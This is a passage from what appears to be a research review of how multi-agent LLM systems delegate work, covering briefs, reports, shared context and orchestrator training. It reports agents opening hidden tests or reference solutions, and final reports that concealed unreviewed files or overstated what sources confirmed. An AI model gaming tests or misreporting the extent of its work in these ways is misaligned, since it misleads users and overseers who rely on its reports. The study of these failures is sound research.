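Two agents can also fail when their combined instructions contain the answer. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) had teams of agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a program that calculates invoices in eight steps. Each agent received only the instructions for its own steps, but the agents could message each other and share files.

Teams of two and four agents each succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten, every time because of rounding. The instructions for the seventh step required the agent to pass on the tax unrounded, and those for the eighth required rounding every figure once, at the end. Two taxes of 1.004 add up to 2.00 if an agent rounds each of them first, but to 2.01 if it rounds only the sum. In the smaller teams, one agent had both steps and could see that the two instructions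 belonged together, while in the teams of eight they were split between two agents.

The agents discussed rounding in all ten runs but never settled it. The decision was not implicit in Yan's sense, since they had noticed the question, but no agent had both the authority and the information to answer it.

Dividing work this finely can be harmless. In the same study, teams of sixteen agents wrote a sixteen-step program, with one step each, and succeeded in all 20 runs under the ordinary rules. The trouble came from one boundary that split a rule in two. This fits Cursor's principle that no two branches should decide the same question.

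Giving one agent the title of coordinator did not solve the problem. Destefanis and Aste tested this on another task, in which two agents held contradictory rules about whether an order for zero items was valid. Teams of eight succeeded in about three-quarters of runs with or without a coordinator. The tests accepted only one of the two rules, so a team could agree on an answer and still fail. The coordinator also had only the title and, unlike an orchestrator, had not read the whole specification or written the other agents' briefs.

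In many of the study's original runs, agents had opened the hidden tests or the reference solution. The researchers therefore blocked access to those files and repeated the coordinator comparison. The three-quarters figure comes from that repeat. They did not repeat the eight-step task, but access to the answers could hardly explain why every team of eight failed it.

### How often agents clash in ordinary work

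Most of these experiments use tasks that researchers chose or wrote because the pieces could clash. Most also use two agents, and in ParallACT the requests come from separate users. An orchestrator with one user's request has more freedom because it can divide the work where the parts depend on each other least, or keep it with one agent.

Xia and colleagues found that how often parallel agents clash depends heavily on the tasks. On tasks they built around 12 functions from Django, a framework for building websites, one agent's change broke the other's work in 97% of runs. They then had agents make 417 pairs of real changes that Django's developers had accepted, working on each pair in parallel. Only one of the 834 runs had a clash. This probably understates the risk, because accepted changes have been reviewed and developers may have already removed the conflicts. The rate for ordinary projects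 is likely between the two figures, and neither is a good estimate of it.

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) studied agents that decide for themselves when to start sub-agents. Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code each attempted 354 programming tasks twice, once with parallel sub-agents available and once without. People then read all 1,062 runs in which sub-agents were available and labelled the coordination problems, finding 804 problems in 650 runs.

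| Problem | Share of the 804 problems |
|---|---|
| Agents collided when writing to shared files | 26.5% |
| The orchestrator started more sub-agents than the time or budget allowed | 19.2% |
| Sub-agents stopped too early | 15.9% |
| A brief left out requirements | 2.9% |
| Agents had no agreement on an interface | 0.6% |

The last row, which comes closest to Yan's concern, has only five cases. Agents far more often overwrote each other's files or ran out of time. In one run, Kimi Code gave 22 parts of a program to 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them, although the task had a 40-minute limit. Only two had reported back when time ran out, and the orchestrator never tested the combined program.

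Five cases is probably an undercount. A reader can easily see one agent overwrite another's file, but when two agents silently choose different data formats, there is little evidence beyond a failed test. All these studies also miss clashes that the tests don't cover, such as the repeated payment requests in the invented shop.

The effect of parallel sub-agents also varied by type of task. On short repairs to existing software, Claude Code solved 59% of tasks with sub-agents available and 83% without, and Kimi Code fell from 77% to 59% when it had them. Codex solved 71% either way. On LoopsBench, whose projects run to tens of thousands of lines, Claude Code solved 21% with sub-agents and 7% without, Codex solved 25% and 21%, and Kimi Code solved 25% both times. Claude Code's gain is only four projects out of 28, so the result needs repeating. But larger projects give separate agents more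 chances to make incompatible decisions, so if such decisions were the main obstacle to parallel work, sub-agents should do the most harm there.

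## What is lost when a search task is delegated and reported back

When two sub-agents each look up a different book, neither answer depends on the other, so the sub-agents cannot make incompatible decisions. If delegation still lowers accuracy on such a task, the handoffs are the most likely cause. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Lost in Delegation* and identified what went wrong in the briefs and reports.

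### Four ways to look up the same facts

Each question asked for several facts of one kind: the release years of five books, the ages at which Nobel laureates received their prize, the economic growth of four countries in a given year, or the launch years of four products. The researchers compared four set-ups:

- a model that answered from memory, without tools;
- a single agent that could search the web and open pages;
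- an orchestrator that had to give every part of the question to a sub-agent (forced delegation);
- an orchestrator that could answer what it knew and delegate the rest (optional delegation).

The orchestrators had no web access. Each sub-agent ran on the same model as its orchestrator, started with only its standing instructions and the brief, and returned only its final answer.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. All four date from 2025 and are well behind today's best, so current models may do better. Each kind of question had one version about facts from 2014 to 2021, which the models could have learned in training, and another about facts from 2025 and 2026, after each model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends).

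For a question about five books, the single agent could make 10 searches and open 15 pages. An orchestrator could call sub-agents 10 times, with up to two searches and three pages per call, so the delegating systems could do twice as much research. The extra research can't explain a loss, though it may explain part of a gain such as Anthropic's 90.2%.

### Accuracy on older and newer facts

The researchers scored each answer by the share of its facts that were correct. This table gives the averages across the four models and four kinds of question.

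| Set-up | Older facts | Facts after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The single agent did almost as well on facts its model had never learned as on other facts, while both delegating set-ups scored about 10 points lower on them. Forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, kind of question and period, better in 10, and the same in one. Letting the orchestrator choose whether to delegate did not help. It answered 21% of items from memory, sometimes wrongly. For instance, gpt-oss dated the 2018 novel *The Room on Rue Amélie* to 2021, but found the right year when it had to delegate.

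The models differed widely. The next table shows how their accuracy on the newer facts changed when they were forced to delegate instead of working as a single agent, for three of the four kinds of question.

| Model | Books | Nobel laureates | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 1.00 → 0.88 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 → 0.60 | 0.93 → 0.90 | 0.89 → 0.35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.85 → 0.62 | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.77 → 0.73 |
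| Qwen3-30B | 0.70 → 0.65 | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.39 → 0.44 |

GPT-5's steep drop on economic growth accounts for more than a third of the average gap on newer facts. But Qwen did better with forced delegation in six of its eight tests, and gained 25 points on newer products. It made the fewest searches and opened the fewest pages of the four models, so a separate sub-agent for each item may have made it search more thoroughly. Claude also improved on older products, from 0.73 to 0.89. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since the newer Nobel set has only 12 questions and the other newer sets have 20 or 30.

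The test was also unlikely to show a benefit from separate contexts. Each question involved at most five items, so a single agent probably wouldn't read enough for a long context to hurt its performance. The results are therefore evidence against delegating short lists of lookups, but they don't show whether delegation helps with research that exceeds one context window.

### A brief about the wrong work

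One of the newer books is *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. The question asked for the release year of each title in a list and apparently did not call them books, since the researchers counted "book" or "novel" as details that an agent had added. GPT-5's training data ends before the novel came out, but there is an older song with the same name by the band Lord Huron. The error then went through both handoffs:

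1. The orchestrator assumed that the title was the song's, and wrote a brief asking when Lord Huron's song first came out.
2. The sub-agent looked up the song and correctly reported 2015.
3. The orchestrator received a plausible year, with nothing to suggest that it belonged to another work.

The brief stated "song" as part of the task, so the sub-agent could not tell that it was a guess. The user's list might have given the sub-agent a clue, because every other title on it was also a book, but that list was only in the orchestrator's context.

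Such guesses were usually right for older books. When GPT-5 was forced to delegate and added the type of work to a brief, it was right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% for newer ones. It named authors much less often for newer books, which suggests some caution, but every author it named for those books was wrong. The details an orchestrator adds are therefore least reliable when it doesn't already know the answer, which is when it most needs a sub-agent.

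A single agent can make the same mistake in a search query. On the newer books, whenever the Claude single agent named a type of work in its first query, it named the wrong one, yet its accuracy was 0.90. Such queries may have been rare, because single agents added fewer details than orchestrators did. But a single agent reads the search results with the user's question still in its context, so it can notice that it searched for the wrong thing.

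The sub-agent that looked up *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, found the evidence but had not been given the question it was meant to answer. GPT-5, the orchestrator, had told it to find the most notable film or short film of that title. The novel appeared in the sub-agent's search results three times, but it kept looking for a film and finally guessed 1913, which the orchestrator gave as its answer.

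### Blocked pages that the orchestrator never sees

When a website blocks a request, a single agent sees the error message and can try another source. When the search is delegated, the sub-agent sees the message, and the orchestrator learns about it only if the sub-agent reports it. Stojanovska and colleagues describe a case in which an orchestrator told a sub-agent to get growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated visitors, but the sub-agent did not report this, and the orchestrator sent further requests that failed for the same reason.

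Sites refused 13% of page visits by the single agent, 17% of those under forced delegation and 20% of those under optional delegation. On items where this happened, the single agent still answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. On items where a page opened but contained no readable text, accuracy was 60%, 50% and 45%, respectively.

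These gaps are much wider than the overall difference between the set-ups, as one would expect if hidden failures were doing harm. They don't prove it, because the blocked items differed between set-ups and some may have been harder. The kind of question may also matter. The researchers counted a growth figure as correct only if it was within 0.1 percentage points of the World Bank's, so a sub-agent that could not reach the World Bank and used another institution's estimate could easily be marked wrong.

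### Figures that look ordinary on their own

An accurate report can also leave out the one fact the orchestrator needed. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the newer models GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The agents reviewed the documents for 11 business deals and wrote reports on anything suspicious. The researchers had planted 73 contradictions by changing a number, such as a company's annual revenue, in only some of the documents.

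In the "required" condition, each sub-agent read its own share of the documents and the orchestrator read none. In the "optional" condition, the orchestrator could read documents itself and decide whether to use sub-agents. All systems had the same spending limit per task. The table shows the share of contradictions that reached each stage, averaged over the three models.

| | Single agent | Optional sub-agents | Required sub-agents |
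|---|---|---|---|
| The agents, taken together, read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both figures reached the agent in charge | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The final report flagged the contradiction | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When sub-agents were required, they read more of the evidence, but most of it never reached the orchestrator. When the sub-agents had read both figures between them, their reports contained both only 35.2% of the time. The final difference between 16.2% and 13.2% is small enough to be due to chance. The loss between reading and reporting is much larger and agrees with what Stojanovska and colleagues found about failed page visits.

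A sub-agent that has seen only one of the two revenue figures has no reason to treat it as important. When different sub-agents had read the two figures, their reports omitted at least one in 73.2% of cases, compared with 50.5% when the same sub-agent had read both. Delegation improved detection when one sub-agent had read both figures. The final report flagged 34.2% of these contradictions, while the single agent flagged 22.5%. When the figures were split between sub-agents, the final report flagged 10.0% and the single agent 18.9%.

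The orchestrator often missed contradictions even when it received both figures. When the figures came from separate reports, it flagged only 17.1% of the contradictions, though there were just 35 such cases. It flagged 72.2% when one sub-agent had supplied both figures, probably because that sub-agent had often pointed out the contradiction itself.

Zhang and colleagues recommend letting sub-agents read overlapping sets of documents and letting the orchestrator read some itself. All three models did best when using sub-agents was optional, but sub-agents contributed little to the results of the two GPT models. Each GPT model used them in fewer than half of its runs, and the sub-agents' reports contained both of the contradictory figures in only one case out of 146. Haiku used sub-agents in every run and flagged 30.1% of the contradictions, compared with 15.8% when it worked alone. The case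 for combining delegation with direct reading therefore depends mainly on one model.

### Better coverage, but fewer admitted gaps

Agents that delegated did much better at finding faults that could be recognised in one place. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked six Claude and GPT models to review collections of 100 to 519 files. The agent had to use sub-agents in half of the 1,200 runs and could not use them in the other half.

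With sub-agents, the agents opened 97.3% of the files on average, up from 86.9% without them, and reported 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%. A sub-agent could recognise many of these defects, such as a service that returned customers' full card numbers, without reading another sub-agent's files. The systems with sub-agents were also allowed to spend more.

In some of the study's runs, at least one file was never opened by any agent. The final report concealed this gap in 80.7% of those runs without sub-agents and 93.8% with them, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the unopened files. The increase came from the Claude models, since the GPT models almost always concealed gaps in both conditions.

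Despite that rise, the number of misleading reports fell with delegation, from about 276 in 600 runs to about 183, because the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. But the number of reports that disclosed a gap fell much more sharply, from about 66 to 12.

One possible reason is that an orchestrator can't disclose that a file went unread if its sub-agent never reported this. Smyth and colleagues did not test this possibility, because they judged only the final report to the user, not the sub-agents' reports to the orchestrator. They quoted Anthropic's warning that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

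### Correct reports doubted and false ones believed

An orchestrator also has to decide whether to believe a report that gives an answer without the evidence for it. In one of the book questions, a gpt-oss sub-agent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator concluded "Subagent is wrong" because it recalled the date as 2022.

Orchestrators rarely challenged correct answers. They questioned or rejected about 3% of all answers, but only 0.2% to 0.3% of the correct ones, so at least 88% of the answers they challenged were wrong.

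More often, an orchestrator sent the same task out again without saying why. It did this after 6.6% of all answers about older facts and 6.4% of the correct ones. For newer facts, the figures were 8.6% and 8.8%. Because orchestrators repeated tasks about as often after correct answers as after answers overall, the repetition was a poor way to catch errors. GPT-5 repeated up to 54% of its tasks on older growth figures, where its answers were nearly all correct with or without delegation, so the repeats mostly used up more searches.

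Orchestrators can also rely too much on what sub-agents report. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 14 models summarise papers and novels from a sub-agent's five-sentence summaries. The researchers had replaced a main claim in each summary with a false one. For example, in the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, they replaced the paper's central idea, "attention", with "convolution". On average, the false claim appeared in 40.1% of the final answers. Models repeated the false claim 26.8% of the time even when they had given the correct one without a sub-agent.

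In a separate test, the agents answered questions about long documents and adopted the sub-agent's false claim 94.7% of the time. The orchestrator could only accept the report or fall back on information it already had. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so these rates measure how readily a sub-agent's mistake spreads, not how often sub-agents make mistakes.

Both studies show the difficulty of judging a report from memory. The orchestrator that rejected 2016 relied on its own memory, as did the models that recognised a false claim about a famous paper. For papers published after their training data ended, models had less to compare the report with and adopted more of the false claims. A source or short quotation in the report could help both when a model's memory conflicts with the report and when the model remembers little about the subject.

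Telling the orchestrator to be more careful helped only a little. When Yang and colleagues told six models to compare each report with what they already knew, the models adopted 29.3% of the false claims instead of 39.0%, but their accuracy with correct reports fell from 68.1% to 63.7%. Telling them instead to check doubtful claims with further tool calls raised that accuracy slightly, from 68.1% to 69.9%, but they still adopted 35.2% of the false claims.

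### Why asking for failure reports was not enough

If hidden failures cause errors, having sub-agents report those failures should help. Stojanovska and colleagues told sub-agents to list the address of every page they could not open, and repeated the questions about newer growth figures with two models.

| Model and set-up | Original instructions | With failure reports | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
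| GPT-5, forced delegation | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5, optional delegation | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss-120b, forced delegation | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120b, optional delegation | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

GPT-5 improved by eight or nine points but remained far behind the single agent, and gpt-oss got worse by about as much. With only 30 questions in each test, even these changes could be due to chance. The remedy also works only if the orchestrator can use the information. A single agent that finds a page blocked can immediately try another, but an orchestrator without web access has to write a new brief and start another sub-agent.

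The researchers also told agents not to repeat a search in different words. Repeated searches fell from 19.4% to 17.7% of consecutive queries with Qwen but rose from 4.4% to 6.6% with GPT-5. Forbidding orchestrators from adding details to briefs would have prevented the mistake about the song, but it would also have removed useful details. In another question, the orchestrator named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which helped the sub-agent find the right book. Requiring orchestrators to accept every report would stop them from rejecting correct answers, but they would also accept false ones.

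Yan's advice to share full traces would deal with the hidden failures more directly. An orchestrator that could read everything its sub-agents had read would see the blocked pages, the second revenue figure and the three search results about *The Calamity Club*. But it would have to hold all that material in its own context, which delegation was meant to avoid.

Stojanovska and colleagues therefore suggest passing on selected evidence and failures, or training models to delegate better. But selecting what to pass on brings back the problem with the revenue figures, because the sub-agent has to choose without knowing what the other sub-agents have found.

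## Do fuller briefs, shared context and training reduce the loss?

The cheapest way to lose less reasoning in a handoff is to write a better brief. A sub-agent may read 60,000 tokens while it works, so a few hundred more in the brief add little to the cost, but it is hard to know what to include.

### What a brief should contain

Anthropic settled on four elements for sub-agent briefs in its Research system: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The instruction to research the semiconductor shortage contained little more than an objective, and it led two sub-agents to research the same supply chains. Boundaries would have given each sub-agent its own industry or period. But a brief can contain all four elements and still not explain why the work is needed.

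In SearchSwarm, Lan and colleagues prompt the orchestrator to include that explanation and to write as if to a collaborator who has just joined the investigation. The brief should explain why the subtask matters to the larger question, what is established, what remains uncertain, and which leads the orchestrator has tried or ruled out. They write that sub-agents without this background tend to search aimlessly or investigate confirmed facts again.

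The orchestrator also has to keep hypotheses separate from facts. That rule addresses GPT-5's mistake of asking a sub-agent for the release date of a song instead of a novel. If the brief had marked "song" as a guess, the sub-agent could have considered a novel.

In substance, the brief in the invented payment example was this:

> Fix the failing purchase test, then run the full test suite.

A brief that followed both sets of rules might read:

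> Find out why the purchase test fails, and fix the cause. The test passed until we moved the payment code into its own module yesterday. It still failed after we restored the old confirmation page, so the page is not the cause. We suspect the new module but have not confirmed it. The shop charged some customers twice last month, so the fix must not allow double charges. Work in the payment module, and use its logs and the provider's manual. Do not edit the test or the order page, which another agent is changing. Report the cause and your evidence for it, every change in how the shop behaves, the explanations you rejected and why, and anything you could not check.

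The sub-agent now has a reason not to resend the payment request, and its report should mention any change that resends it. But the longer brief helps only because the orchestrator connected the customers' complaint with the failing test, and in the original example the two seemed unrelated. Requiring the orchestrator to explain why the subtask matters may prompt it to look back at what the user said, but it could still miss the connection.

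### What the tests of fuller briefs show

Lan and colleagues tested their SearchSwarm design with DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 questions from BrowseComp. The model scored 47.7 without delegation, 50.0 with a delegation tool that had only a bare description, and 57.7 with the full design. The first gain is about five questions and could be chance, but the second is less likely to be.

The test does not isolate the effect of giving reasons. The full design also encourages the model to delegate more, which it did, and includes instructions to explore several hypotheses in parallel and check what sub-agents report. Some of its instructions, such as comparing candidates side by side and not repeating nearly identical searches, could help an agent that never delegates. A fairer test would remove only the background from the briefs and keep the rest of the design.

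*AOrchestra* (2026) comes closer to that test, using 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Sub-agents received either a task instruction alone, the orchestrator's entire context, or the parts of its history that the orchestrator had selected and condensed for the subtask. The third version scored highest. Sub-agents with only an instruction lacked details from earlier steps, while those with the full context also received much irrelevant material. The ranking is tentative with so few questions, but it suggests that a fuller brief works better than either a bare instruction or a complete copy of the context.

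### Reports that an orchestrator can check

SearchSwarm's rules for reports are stricter than its rules for briefs. Every important conclusion needs a citation to a source that states or directly entails it. If the sub-agent saw only a search engine's excerpt and never opened the page, it has to label the citation as excerpt-only. It also has to admit gaps and give the specific reason it rejected each candidate answer.

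That last rule preserves part of the rationale. In the payment example, the orchestrator would have learned that the credentials worked and the amounts matched to the cent. The rules do not require a list of pages that failed to open, though when Stojanovska and colleagues requested one, the results were mixed.

Lan and colleagues publish one investigation in detail. The user wanted to identify a motorway from several clues, including that its lead construction consortium had built the first section of a national railway upgrade. Three sub-agents all proposed the Coomera Connector in Queensland. The orchestrator noticed that different consortia had built the road and the railway, and that only one company, Fulton Hogan, belonged to both. It asked another sub-agent whether Fulton Hogan had led each consortium.

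The brief listed exact questions and search terms but omitted the user's clue and the fact that the clue's wording was in doubt. So even this showcase brief left out the reason that SearchSwarm's own rules require.

The sub-agent reported that Fulton Hogan had led both. Its main evidence for the railway was a page on the company's website stating that a project director from Fulton Hogan headed the consortium. The sub-agent inferred from this that the company itself had led the consortium. Its report quoted the sentence, so the orchestrator could see that this was an inference, yet the orchestrator wrote in its final answer that the page "confirms" the company's leadership.

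The final answer also contradicts itself. It cites a source for the claim that the name "Coomera Connector" was first revealed in August 2025, but elsewhere it quotes a 2021 parliamentary document that uses the name. Citations let a reader find such mistakes, but the orchestrator did not catch this one.

Orchestrators seem to follow their sub-agents' citations. On GAIA, SearchSwarm's trained orchestrator used 26.4% of its tool calls to open web pages and only 11.1% to run searches. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the orchestrator checking its sub-agents' sources, but they do not report how often it found an error.

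When a result is too long for a report, a sub-agent can save it to a file and return only the location. The orchestrator can open the file if it needs to, and can pass it on without retyping or summarising it. Lu and colleagues used files this way in their project to formalise a theorem about quantum states. An inexpensive agent searched the existing library for useful results and wrote a memo. The orchestrator could attach the memo to the brief of the agent that wrote the proof, so the second agent read the first one's own words. A file avoids one round of summarising, but it still contains only what its author thought worth saving.

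### The cost of copying the whole context

With a forked context, the orchestrator doesn't have to choose what to pass on. The price of a fork depends largely on caching. Model providers can store their processing of the beginning of an input and reuse it, usually at a lower price, when a later request begins with exactly the same text. *ContextPipe* (2026) proposes giving each sub-agent a byte-for-byte copy of the reusable part of its parent's input, because otherwise the sub-agent's first request can't reuse any of the stored processing. A fork that began with different standing instructions would lose this advantage.

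According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), forks in Claude Code share the parent's cache. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) describes a modification to Codex that keeps the shared part in memory as long as either the parent or the fork needs it.

Token counts can overstate costs because cached text is often billed at a discount. The robot system that Lee and colleagues tested used nearly five times as many tokens without sub-agents as with them, but it cost only 2.4 times as much. They do not explain the difference, but caching is a likely reason.

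Cached text still takes up space in the context window and can distract the model. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (2026), an orchestrator directing several robots on a rescue mission used 1.16 million tokens per run and achieved 83.1% rescue success when given the full history. When given a summary of the current state, it used 0.41 million and achieved 98.1%. Summaries may suit rescue missions unusually well, because where the robots are now matters more than how they got there, while the reasons behind a design decision are harder to reduce to a current state.

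*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates how much of a long context an agent needs. The researchers had GPT-6 Luna label which earlier steps each step in recorded sessions depended on. They calculated that keeping only the material each subtask needed would have saved 8% of input tokens and 2% of the cost in the shortest sessions, and 33% of input tokens and 30% of the cost in the longest.

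These estimates come from labelling finished sessions, where it is already known which material later steps used. An orchestrator writing a brief has to predict this. The estimates also do not show whether the agents would have done as well with less context.

A fork is also a poor choice for a reviewer. The Claude Code handbook recommends forking to continue a line of reasoning elsewhere, but not to check that reasoning. In Cognition's experience, too, reviewers work best without the coder's context.

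### Shared notes and stored traces

Agents can also keep a shared record and read from it as needed. Lu and colleagues' agents shared a memory of proof strategies, counterexamples and failed attempts so that later agents wouldn't investigate the same dead ends. The orchestrator could attach notes to a sub-agent's brief, such as a list of statements known to be false. The system also kept the results of finished sub-agents, so the orchestrator could retrieve them after its context had been compacted.

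The agents also shared a readable outline of the mathematics, called a blueprint, with links to the corresponding Lean code. The blueprint sometimes became inaccurate as agents edited it, even where the code was right. The researchers added steps to keep the two consistent and reviewed the blueprint six times, finding 10 to 30 problems each time.

The corrections that took the most work came from assumptions made early in the project. In one case, agents proved a theorem for a much narrower class of quantum states than the researchers intended, and many later results depended on it. Lean accepted the proofs because they were valid. Shared notes would not have prevented this, and might have spread the assumption further.

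Lu and colleagues recorded $20,206 in model costs for the whole library. Their success shows that such notes can support a very large project, but they did not run the project without the notes, so it is unclear how much the notes contributed.

*Harness as a Language* (2026) describes a way to pass on history without filling the sub-agent's context. The orchestrator gives the sub-agent a program object containing the outputs of the orchestrator and earlier agents. If the sub-agent prints the object, it sees only the last part, up to a set number of characters, but it can search the rest with code. The orchestrator must also copy its original instructions word for word and summarise what has been done and what remains. The sub-agent can therefore recover a detail that the summary omits, if it has a reason to look for it.

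Stored traces can also preserve a sub-agent's work for the orchestrator to use later. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the harness records every sub-agent's full transcript, including its tool calls. The orchestrator can start a new sub-agent with fresh advice or resume an earlier one from its exact context, so a sub-agent that ran out of turns on a promising attempt can continue with everything it had learned. The agents share a limit of 50 model calls, so continuing one attempt leaves fewer calls for others.

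These arrangements reduce the damage from a bad summary because the original text still exists, though reading it costs tokens.

### Training a model on examples of delegation

When Lan and colleagues gave the SearchSwarm design to Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model built for web research, the rules in the prompt had no effect and the model never called a sub-agent. It needed special training to delegate. Not all models do, since DeepSeek V3.2, a larger model, delegated under the same design.

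The researchers trained it in three steps:

1. They ran the SearchSwarm design on research questions from two public collections and recorded everything the agents wrote and read. In some runs, one model played both roles. In others, a stronger model directed a weaker one, because unreliable reports force an orchestrator to check more carefully.
2. They kept orchestrators' traces only if the final answer was correct, and sub-agents' traces only if they belonged to such a run. They also removed runs with faults such as invented citations or repeated identical tool calls. From the mixed pairs, they kept only the orchestrators' traces.
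3. They trained the model to predict the text that the agents in the remaining traces had written.

Let $w_{t,j}$ be the $j$-th token that an agent wrote at step $t$, and $h_t$ everything in its context before that step. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \sum_j \log p_\theta(w_{t,j} \mid w_{t,1}, \dots, w_{t,j-1}, h_t)$$

The sum covers the agent's reasoning and tool calls, including the briefs, but not the search results or sub-ag reports it receives. Training on the orchestrator's traces therefore teaches the model to respond to reports but not to write them. The model learns to write reports by training on the sub-agents' traces.

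The score rose from 43.4 to 68.1 on BrowseComp and from 46.7 to 73.3 on the Chinese version. More than 70% of the orchestrator's tool calls on these two benchmarks now went to sub-agents. Lan and colleagues also trained a general model, Qwen3-30B, on the same data, and it scored 66.5 on 200 BrowseComp questions.

About a third of the improvement remained when the trained model worked without sub-agents. With delegation off and a single context of 128,000 tokens, it scored 52.0 on the 200-question subset, against 43.5 for the original model. It had apparently learned to break down problems and keep track of its progress, which also helps an agent working alone. The other two-thirds of the improvement includes the benefit of the extra context and work that sub-agents provide.

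The result also does not show that the trained model loses less in its handoffs. Lan and colleagues selected traces by whether the final answer was right, so a brief that omitted something important stayed in the training data if the agents still answered correctly. They did not compare the briefs or reports before and after training.

### Training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a different method, Agent Swarm, which lets the K2.5 model from the Chinese company Moonshot create its own sub-agents and run them in parallel. Kimi's announcement gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company gave figures of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6.

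In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned high rewards. The Kimi Team trained only the orchestrator this way. They kept the sub-agents fixed because a final answer is a poor guide to each sub-agent's work: the answer can be right although one of them made a mistake, or wrong although most did well. The reward has three parts:

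$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, because early in training it can default to doing everything itself. That reward alone would encourage it to start many sub-agents with no useful work, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete. The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures how well the system completed the whole task. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training, so only the final result counts by the end.

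The Kimi Team also limit what they call critical steps. If $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ the number taken by its $i$-th sub-agent, then

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right)$$

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which then take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the agents took 53 steps in total. If the orchestrator splits the same work into 17, 17 and 18 steps, the stage counts as only 19. The limit therefore rewards speed and an even division of work, but not low token use.

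K2.5 scored 60.6% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 78.4% with Agent Swarm. On WideSearch, which asks agents to fill in large tables from the web, the swarm raised its score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given level of accuracy three to 4.5 times as fast. These comparisons show the benefit of using the swarm, but they don't isolate the effect of the training, because the Kimi Team give no benchmark scores for an orchestrator without that training.

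This method can improve briefs indirectly, since a brief that leads to a better answer earns a higher reward. It can't teach the sub-agents to write better reports, because the training doesn't change them. If they tend to leave out failed searches, the orchestrator can only learn to ask for those searches.

### How current models perform as orchestrators

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks of eight kinds, from downloading sets of files to finding the cause of a software failure. The orchestrators could not use tools or answer by themselves, and the researchers hid part of each task from them, so they had to rely on sub-agents. All ten chose their sub-agents from the same pool of smaller models.

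GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. Newer models have since overtaken both. Despite its training, Kimi K2.5 came ninth both overall, with 32.8, and on the tasks taken from WideSearch. It ran the most sub-agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with fewer. K2.5 did comparatively well at finding causes of failures and at a treasure hunt that required two kinds of sub-agent. Its training may have depended on Moonshot's own harness and sub-agents, or on the orchestrator being able to use tools itself.

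A language model also graded how well each orchestrator divided the work, assigned it and combined the results. Orchestrators scored lowest overall on combining the results. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found with the business documents, where orchestrators flagged few contradictions between figures from separate reports, even when they had received both.

SwarmBench can't show whether a strong model should delegate, because it doesn't test GPT-5.4 working alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model tested both as an orchestrator and alone. It averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone, and orchestrating gave the better score on six of the eight kinds of task. The biggest gain, from 16.1 to 40.4, was on questions about collections of documents that averaged more than 200,000 tokens. It did worse as an orchestrator at downloading files and finding the causes of failures.

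Gao and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no further training. They had a model review earlier runs and write down successful ways of organising the work, practical tips, and each sub-agent's strengths and weaknesses. With these notes in its context, GPT-5.4 improved by 6.4 points at finding causes of failures and 6.5 at writing long texts, but by only 0.3 on the document questions. Removing the notes about sub-agents hurt performance the most, which suggests that an orchestrator delegates better when it has information about its sub-agents. However, the notes came from runs on SwarmBench itself, so they may help less with unfamiliar work.

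### Is delegation a form of context management?

Lan and colleagues view SearchSwarm as really a single agent managing its own context. This view justifies comparing it with single agents that discard or summarise old material, and that choice of comparison affects how good their results look.

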